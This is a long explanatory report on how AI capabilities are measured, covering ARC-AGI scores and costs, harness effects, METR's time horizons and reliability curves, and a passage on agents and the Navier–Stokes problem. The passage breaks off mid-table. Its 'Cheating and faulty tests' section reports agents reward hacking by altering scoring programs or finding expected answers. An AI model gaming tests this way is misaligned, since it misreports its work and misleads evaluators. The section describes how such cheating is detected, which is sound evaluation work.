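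Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes the shapes in one task as spaceships. In each of the three example inputs, a few coloured cells sit inside a ship at the exhaust end. In the output, those cells are outside the ship and extend its nose in the direction of travel. To solve the task, a person has to see which cells form a ship, which coloured cells lie inside it and which end is the front, then draw the new grid with every cell correct. A language model usually receives the same grid as rows of digits, one digit for each colour. Land's system failed this task in all 29 attempts.

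Several rules can fit the examples equally well. In another task, the examples show something like water flowing downwards, but one test grid adds walls, which appear in none of the examples. The solver has to guess that the walls block the water.

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made this kind of search less effective, and its rules take more steps to work out. People need about 30 seconds on average for a task from the first version and about 300 for one from the second. At Simon and Newell's rate, they would go through about five states of knowledge in the first case and fifty in the second. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static grids with games without instructions.

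### The o3 preview at two levels of sampling

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on the first version of ARC-AGI, at two levels of sampling. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 75.7% at the lower level and 87.5% at the higher one. The higher level used about 172 times as much computation, according to a note quoted in Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. The extra computation roughly halved the share of unsolved tasks, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The score rose by an average of about 1.6 percentage points for each doubling of computation.

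The price is much less certain than the score. Running the lower level on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 each, which would put the higher level at about $2,900 each. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the foundation first estimated about $3,000 a puzzle for the higher level and later raised its estimate, possibly to $30,000. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* puts the lower level at around $200 a puzzle, based on the prices of another OpenAI model, o1-pro. Only the assumed price of the computation changed between the two estimates.

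Scores fell on ARC-AGI-2, where the o3 model scored only 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post that quotes the foundation's results. At high-compute settings, the model failed to respond or ran out of time on most tasks, so the test did not show whether more search would have helped.

### Land's search-and-judge system

Johan Land, an independent researcher, built his system from commercial models. He had found that on hard ARC-AGI-2 tasks the models' most common answer is often wrong, so the system needed varied attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer that only one or two of them had reached.

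The system starts with eight attempts, some reasoning in text and others writing a program to transform the grids. If these agree strongly, it stops there. Otherwise it makes 29 attempts in all, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight reason in text, ten work from a picture of the grids, and eleven write programs. The pictures are slightly distorted on purpose. Exact pictures gave worse results, possibly because the models went back to reading the grid cell by cell.

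Next, three judges, all running GPT-5.2, each read every attempt in full, including the reasoning and any program code. Each judge picks the two answers it rates most likely to be right, and may build a new answer from parts of several attempts. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one. The system submits the two grids with the most points, since ARC-AGI-2 allows people and machines two guesses at each test grid.

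In one task the rule was to stamp a pattern onto marked places. Twelve attempts produced the same wrong grid, eight produced a different wrong grid, and one was right. A vote would have used both guesses on the wrong grids. The judges noticed that the attempts all did the stamping the same way and differed only in how they handled the edge of the grid, so they used one guess for each possibility, and one was correct.

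Land's results on the 167 public test grids distinguish search from selection. At least one attempt was right on 144 grids, a coverage of 86%. By his figures, submitting the two most common answers would have solved 120. The judges recovered seven more where the right answer was in a minority, and assembled one correct answer that no attempt had produced, bringing the total to 128, or 77%. Judging took only 13% of the total cost, but the judges passed over a correct attempt on 17 grids. One was the grid with walls, where they chose the majority answer, which ignored the walls.

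Land also tried systems that worked in stages, such as one that used a first attempt to generate hints for a second. He dropped them because the hints narrowed the range of ideas. This fits the copying that Gu and colleagues found in chains of attempts, but Land did not compare the two approaches with equal amounts of computation.

ARC Prize bases its official scores for commercial models on a "semi-private" set of tasks that it does not publish. In February 2026 it announced a score of 72.9% for Land's system, then the highest on its leaderboard. The table lists this result with other published scores and costs. All the scores are from semi-private sets except NVARC's. NVARC won the foundation's 2025 competition, and its score is from a fully private competition set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports its cost.

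| System | Version | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, less sampling | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | About $17, later about $200 |
| o3 preview, more sampling | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | About $3,000, later possibly $30,000 |
| Land's system | ARC-AGI-1 | 94.5% | $11.40 |
| NVARC | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | ARC-AGI-2 | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
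| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement system | ARC-AGI-2 | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's system | ARC-AGI-2 | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Land's system scored twenty points higher than GPT-5.2 alone, at about twenty times the cost. Some of that gain may come from mixing three companies' models rather than making more attempts, but Land did not have the money to test the parts separately. Each full run cost about $2,400, and both of his headline scores come from a single run.

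The cost also depends on how well the companies' servers are working. The same system cost $19.69 a task on the public set, about half as much as in the official run. Even in the public run, only 2,216 of 14,106 calls to GPT-5.2 succeeded, and Land suspects that failed calls and retries inflated the official bill.

Google overtook him later in February 2026, when it announced 84.6% for an updated version of its parallel-thinking mode, Gemini 3 Deep Think, nearly double the preview's score. Better reasoning may not account for all of the rise, because models have become familiar with the puzzles. When the foundation tested an earlier version of Deep Think, the model's reasoning trace included the right colour for each digit, although the prompt never mentioned colours. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

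### Average person, best of a panel, any two people

Land's paper also lists a human panel at 100% and $17 a task, but the average person scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the forum post on o3. Both figures can be true because 60% is the score of a typical participant working alone, while 100% means that every task was solved by at least two people within two guesses each.

The foundation tested more than 400 people to make sure every task was solvable, and *ARC Prize 2025* reports that between two and ten people tried each task. The 100% figure is therefore closer to a condition for including a task than to a measurement of how well people do, and it doesn't require any one participant to have solved every task.

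Suppose ten people try a task, and each independently has a 60% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.99%, and the chance that at least two do is 99.8%. With a panel of three, the chance that at least two succeed is only 65%. These figures would be lower for hard tasks, but panel size would still greatly affect the score. The same ten people could be reported at 60% or at nearly 100%, depending on whether the score measures individuals or the panel.

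The average person's score corresponds to a machine's average score on a single attempt. The "best of a panel" score, which counts a task as solved if anyone on the panel solved it, corresponds to coverage, and Land's system reached 86% coverage on the public set. The "any two people" standard is stricter because two of the machine's attempts would have to be right. The stamping task would fail this standard because only one attempt succeeded.

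None of these human figures is equivalent to the 72.9%, because Land's system had to choose its answers without knowing which attempts were right. The closest human equivalent would be a group of people who work on a task separately and then give their notes to three others, who pick two answers. None of the human figures was measured that way. The system beat the typical person working alone but failed on tasks that some people can solve. Its score is not evidence that it searches better than a group of people would.

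The $17 is also hard to compare with the cost of Land's system, because he does not state whether the $17 covers one person's attempt or the whole panel's. If it covers one person's, a panel of ten would cost $170 a task, more than four times the system's official cost.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and has at most five keys and an undo button, and in some games can also click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

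A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

A machine that takes 20 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The score for a level cannot exceed 115%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes one fifteenth of the total and the last five fifteenths. A machine that finishes only the first four can score at most ten fifteenths for the game, however efficiently it plays.

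The foundation squared the ratio to discourage brute force. In a trial competition in 2025, the top two entries both tried as many actions as they could, hoping to find a winning combination, and the better one scored 12.58%. But the score penalises only actions taken in the game, not reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the model, so a model could consider thousands of possible moves before making one without lowering its score. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how much experience of a game a player needs, but not how much the player searches between moves.

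The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 has changed since the launch. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline was originally the second-best of the ten players. ARC Prize now uses the upper median of the people who completed each level, which is the third-fastest if four or five did. This is easier to match, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

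People average less than 100% on this scale. Suppose four of the ten players complete a level, in 10, 12, 20 and 40 actions. The baseline is 20 actions. The two fastest players reach the cap of 115%, the third scores 100%, the fourth scores 25%, and the other six score zero. The average is about 36%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

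A forum user, momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" games and AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers picked a measure that would give the result they wanted. momom2 is right that taking the baseline only from people who succeeded sets it well above the average person, but the charge of manipulation goes too far, since the foundation published its formula and its reasons. *ARC-AGI-3* also tracks a "best first-run playthrough", which could have served as a stricter baseline. It combines the fewest actions that anyone took on each level, even if they came from different people.

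### The same model on two harnesses

The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two slightly later models did no better, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how they failed. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a different game for the arcade classic Breakout.

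By late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. OpenAI investigated and attributed the low score to the foundation's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The model could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

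The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. This comparison is unsound because OpenAI measured Sol on the public games, which are easier than the hidden games used for official scores. In a reply quoted in the article, Chollet rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

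The foundation had good reason to distrust custom harnesses. In earlier tests, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the gain on the first game came from strategies that people had put into the harness. OpenAI's two settings contain no such advice about the games.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published the results together. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses OpenAI's compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs for the semi-private games.

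| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Very high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Changing the harness made more difference than changing the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness with maximum effort. The Standard harness discards private reasoning after each move but keeps the visible reply, where a model can still think when private reasoning is switched off. This may also explain the dip at low effort on the Standard harness.

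OpenAI treats the higher score as the result and says in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize treats the scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future human-level system should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but did not claim that Astra had reached human-level general intelligence.

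The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a human player does not forget every thought after pressing a key. The Standard harness is better for measuring progress between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score, so the newer model is much better at these games whichever harness one prefers.

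### Fewer actions at a higher price

Astra, run on the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

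Some of Astra's advantage may come from keeping better records. Its notes listed each game's objects, coordinates, rules and planned moves in a shorthand of its own, while the human testers had nothing to write on. In a separate test with a more elaborate harness, Astra could also run code, and for one maze game it wrote programs to find routes and predict the movements of guards. Such programs can search many routes without using any actions. ARC Prize counts those results as the combined work of the model and its tools.

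The semi-private set has 55 games, so Astra's best run cost about $342 a game. The foundation paid its testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or about $18 for a completed game. Astra therefore cost about 19 times as much per game as paying one person to complete it, and roughly twice as much as paying ten.

Systems that cannot call a commercial model are still far behind. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 on the hidden games of the foundation's current competition, where entries have nine hours to run and no internet access. The gap between this score and Astra's 99.9% reflects limits on entrants' hardware and models as well as the quality of their methods.

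Scores and action counts don't show whether people and models learn the games in similar ways. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) allows a direct comparison by pairing recordings of 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games with published runs by language models, including Astra's on the Provider Adapter. Researchers had no such recordings for four-in-a-row. However, the collection contains only the 144 successful playthroughs, and the instructions prioritized detailed commentary over speed, so it is better suited to studying how people form and revise ideas about a game than to estimating how well the average person plays.

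## Research engineering tasks and the measurement of gains over time

A typical ARC-AGI-2 task takes a person about five minutes. Research engineering, the programming and experiments that go into building AI models, takes hours or weeks, and a person's work keeps improving during that time. Comparisons between people and AI systems therefore depend on how much time each is given. Many of the best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

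### RE-Bench and the eight-hour crossing

METR's RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, has seven environments. Each gives the solver a computer with powerful graphics chips and a problem with a solution that a program can score. In one, the solver has to make a training script run faster without changing its result. In another, the solver repairs a language model with scrambled word representations. In a third, the solver uses small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run.

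The human baseline came from 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. A score of 0 corresponds to the starting solution and 1 to a strong reference solution. The experts scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%. With two hours per environment, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

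METR gave the agents several shorter runs that added up to the time budget and counted the best run, so the agents' 32-hour result does not reflect 32 hours of continuous work. Runs could be as short as 30 minutes, in which case an eight-hour budget allowed 16 of them. The 32-hour human figure also combines separate attempts.

An invented example shows how this sets the crossing point. Suppose a 30-minute run scores 0 with probability 0.6, 0.4 with probability 0.3 and 0.7 with probability 0.1, and the agent gains nothing from running longer. People average 0.10 after two hours. After eight hours, half score 0.4 and half score 0.9.

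| Total time | Agent, one run | Agent, best of all runs | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.19 | 0.45 (4 runs) | 0.10 |
| 8 hours | 0.19 | 0.64 (16 runs) | 0.65 |
| 32 hours | 0.19 | 0.70 (64 runs) | 0.87 (best of 4) |

With a single run, the agent would fall behind humans well before eight hours. Repeated runs delay this to about eight hours, but they cannot raise the agent's score above 0.7, the best it reaches in any run. They help only because the scoring program can pick the best run with almost no extra work.

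METR has since made the same kind of comparison in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person produce the same improvement; the agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, with most of the time going into ideas that failed.

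Six models then started from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 a run. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced none that held up when checked. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR calls its figure for the human cost very uncertain. If that figure averages over early steps that were easier to find, the comparison understates the agents' performance.

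### How METR derives a time horizon

RE-Bench scores are difficult to compare with scores on other tests. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, instead used a familiar unit, the time a skilled person takes to do a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. The suite combines RE-Bench with shorter tasks, some of which take a person only seconds. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the version METR introduced in January 2026.

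METR first measures how long each task takes people. About four professionals attempt a typical task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 60, 120 and 240 minutes and the fourth fails, the task length is recorded as 120 minutes. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

A model then makes six independent runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

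log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and α and β are constants fitted for each model. Suppose β is 0.6 and p is 50% at 120 minutes. Halving the human time adds 0.6 to the left-hand side, so p is 65% for a one-hour task and 77% for a half-hour task. Reaching 80% takes about 2.3 halvings, so this model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes.

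A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and an agent that completes one is usually several times faster than a person. The agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be well above or below 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would help mainly with the mixed third, unless some of the tasks it always failed have a success rate too low to show up in six runs.

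METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The horizon therefore leaves out much of the work best suited to large numbers of parallel agents.

The human data also has problems. METR's contractors average about five years' experience but know nothing about the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knew the code would often be faster. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is "exceedingly small" and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic. He quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, including automatic scoring and how few tasks penalise mistakes. Both favour trial and error, so they probably favour agents that search widely.

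### The series to 2026 and its doubling time

Most of the values below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from METR's May 2026 update.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
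| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The latest values are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that a model usually completes and tasks it usually fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

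Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to the suite. On the new suite, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old suite, and 89 days since 2024. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, a 131-day doubling time by about 7, and an 89-day doubling time by about 17.

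Part of the difference comes from the tasks. Changing the task suite lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper even though the models didn't change. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks have measured human completion times. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that restrains extreme values in a fitted curve, and the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

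*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in the human times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that affects all tasks equally shifts every model's horizon together and does not change the trend. The trend would change if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

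Nguyen and Fithian question whether every doubling represents the same amount of progress. They let difficulty for the models vary freely with the time humans need, instead of assuming the straight line in METR's formula. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks at the two ends of that range are about equally hard for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is then much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress through the flat region would look fast on METR's chart even if the models were improving at a steady rate.

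METR published another update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evidence for the exponential trend is therefore strongest for tasks that a program can score.

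### Cheating and faulty tests

An agent can pass an automatic test without doing the work, for example by altering the scoring program or finding the expected answer. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for these "reward hacks", and several people review the suspicious runs before METR finalizes the scores.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR did not regard these figures as robust.

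Suppose a model attempts a long task six times, succeeding honestly twice, cheating twice and failing twice. Its success rate is 33% if cheats count as failures, 50% if METR leaves them out, and 67% if they count as successes. On the curve with β = 0.6, raising the success rate at a given task length from 33% to 67% lengthens the horizon by a factor of about five. Sol's estimates differ by a factor of about 25, partly because so few tasks are long enough to constrain the highest estimates.

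None of these rules is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Excluding cheats may overstate a model's ability, since it may cheat mostly when it is stuck. Counting cheats as successes measures the ability to pass the test, which is rarely what anyone wants to know. Parallel search makes the problem worse because, with enough attempts, even a rarely used loophole will produce a passing result.

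Tests can also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 software faults that people had checked for soundness. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In September the research institute Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

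A model that writes correct fixes could therefore lose points on up to a sixth of the problems, while one that has memorized the original fix could pass. Making hundreds of attempts could also raise the score, because one of several correct fixes might happen to be the kind a faulty test accepts. Small differences between high scores on this benchmark are thus poor evidence that one model is better than another.

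### Reliability beyond 50%

A 50% success rate is useful to someone who can check several attempts and keep a good one, but anyone else needs a much more reliable model. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's main chart does not address reliable performance at all. METR does publish 80% horizons, but measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

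The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate success at other lengths. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human-equivalent work. Success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work:

p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. With a two-hour horizon, p is 25% for a four-hour task and about 6% for an eight-hour task. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, or 39 minutes here, and the 99% horizon is under two minutes.

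METR's logistic curve from the earlier example gives a 23% chance of success on an eight-hour task, compared with 6% under constant hazard. Ten independent parallel attempts would include at least one success 93% of the time under the logistic curve but only 48% under constant hazard. Both of these figures are too high if some tasks are nearly impossible for the model, since repeated attempts at those tasks would almost all fail.

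Later work favoured a slower decline. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 for a constant hazard and below 1 for a falling one. The parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In 2026 Ord accepted that agents' hazard probably falls as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a horizon curve cannot show this, because it compares different tasks rather than the same task at two lengths. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks of every length and eight hours on the other half. It succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 39% of three-hour tasks. The decline slows as if the agent's hazard fell over time, although its hazard on each task is constant. It slows because fewer of the agent's successes on longer tasks come from the half with the 30-minute half-life.

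Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant, two runs at a one-hour task expose the agent to the same total risk as one run at a two-hour task. The chance that both one-hour runs succeed should then equal the success rate for two-hour tasks, and in the example each figure is 45%. If both one-hour runs succeed more often than that, the hazard may rise during a task.

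For the five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao finds that both runs did succeed more often, which counts against a constant or falling hazard. On the newer suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found that requiring four successes out of four shortened the horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4, whereas a constant hazard would shorten it by a factor of four.

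The result still does not establish that agents perform worse or lose track of the task as they work longer. The time a task takes humans may be an imprecise measure of its difficulty, so an agent may tend to pass every run of some tasks and fail every run of others of the same length. Runs launched together may also share server faults, although Zhao reduces this problem by comparing runs from different batches. To settle the question, researchers would need to lengthen the same task and record where agents fail.

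### Better model, bigger budget or better search

A higher score can come from a better model at a fixed budget, a larger budget for the same model, or a better search method. Suppose a company's systems follow these two curves on a test.

| Computation per problem | $1 | $10 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Curve B | 33% | 50% | 65% |

Last year's model, with majority voting, follows curve A and scored 40% at $10 a problem. The company now announces 50%. It may have trained a better model that follows curve B and tested it at $10. It may have kept the old model and spent $100 a problem. Or it may have replaced the vote with a better way of choosing answers, so that the old model now follows curve B at $10. Nobody could tell which of these happened from the two scores alone. To settle it, the company would have to publish the budget and test the old model with the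 new search method.

When the system and the budget both change, the share of the gain credited to each depends on which change is counted first. Moving from curve A at $1 to curve B at $10 raises the score from 30% to 50%. If the budget changes first, it adds 10 points and the new curve adds another 10, so the better system gets credit for half the gain. If the curve changes first, it adds 3 points and the budget adds 17. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the better system gains more from the larger budget.

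METR's horizons combine all three sources. METR chooses a suitable harness for each model and checks that it had enough tokens. This is a sensible way to find out what a system can do, but it makes the cause of an improvement hard to identify. Kwa and colleagues attribute the gains to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, reasoning and tool use. Marcus thinks much of the recent advance came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses rather than larger models. The horizons alone cannot settle the disagreement, because either a better model or a better harness would raise them.

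*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* proposes a common unit, compute-equivalent gain, for improvements made after a model's initial training. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance by the same amount. Suppose models trained with 1, 5 and 25 units of compute score 40%, 50% and 60% without the technique. If the technique raises the smallest model's score from 40% to 50%, its gain is 5. If it raises that score to 55%, the gain is about 11, which is halfway between 5 and 25 on a logarithmic scale.

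Most of the techniques in that survey had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. The estimates come from published results rather than new experiments, and a technique's gain can vary by task. Fine-tuning for these techniques typically costs less than 1% of the original training, but the gain figures exclude the cost of each use. Tree search on the Game of 24 needed about 280 model calls per puzzle. A company with few hard questions might pay for that, while one that answers millions of questions a day might save money by training a larger model.

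### A common index and the price of a score

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. This puts a model tested only on hard benchmarks on the same scale as one tested only on easy ones, as long as enough other models connect the two sets. Epoch puts GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167.

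As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the index can cover more benchmarks than METR's measure because it does not tie ability to an outside unit such as human time. For the same reason, 150 points mean nothing on their own. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, equates about five points with one doubling of the 80% time horizon, a conversion other analysts have also used. Epoch's recent trend of about 15 points a year would then mean three doublings a year, or one every four months. This agrees with METR's more recent estimates, but it is weak independent confirmation because the conversion comes from METR's own results.

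The conversion is riskier beyond the models METR has tested. Naam compares such projections with records of work inside AI companies. From those records, he estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The projected horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap may exist because METR's human times come from people new to the project, and an expert can be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the rest mainly to the messiness of real work. He also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for vague instructions and broken tools, so the exact ratio is uncertain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports continued improvement on work inside the company, with success on two-to-four-hour research tasks rising from 23% to 46% between March and October.

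Another way to measure progress is to fix a benchmark score and track the price of reaching it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that this price fell by a factor of five to ten a year. To separate the causes, they looked only at open models, where competition leaves less room for profit margins to change, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. They attribute the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

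If the price fell tenfold in a year, the 50% score that cost $100 on curve A would cost $10. A customer with a $10 budget would see the score rise from 40% to 50%, even if cheaper chips or lower profit margins caused much of the change. The price of the best available score can rise at the same time, because developers often set new records with more expensive models and longer searches.

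## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used several million dollars' worth of computing on one mathematical problem. A group of about 10,000 agents produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow, can break down. Unlike contests and benchmarks, which have known answers and often human scores, this problem had no answer or score to compare with, because mathematicians had tried for about 90 years without settling it.

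### The problem and its four versions

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. Each small parcel accelerates according to the pressure around it, its friction with neighbouring parcels (viscosity), and any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blowup. Viscosity evens out differences in speed, but nobody knew whether it always does this fast enough to prevent a blowup. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the answer has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast. A blowup would mark a point where the equations stop describing the fluid.

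In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem. The official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, lists four statements, and proving any one counts as a solution.

| Version | Space | Outside force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited in every direction | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
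| B | Repeating, like a tiled pattern | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| C | Unlimited in every direction | Any smooth force | Some flow breaks down |
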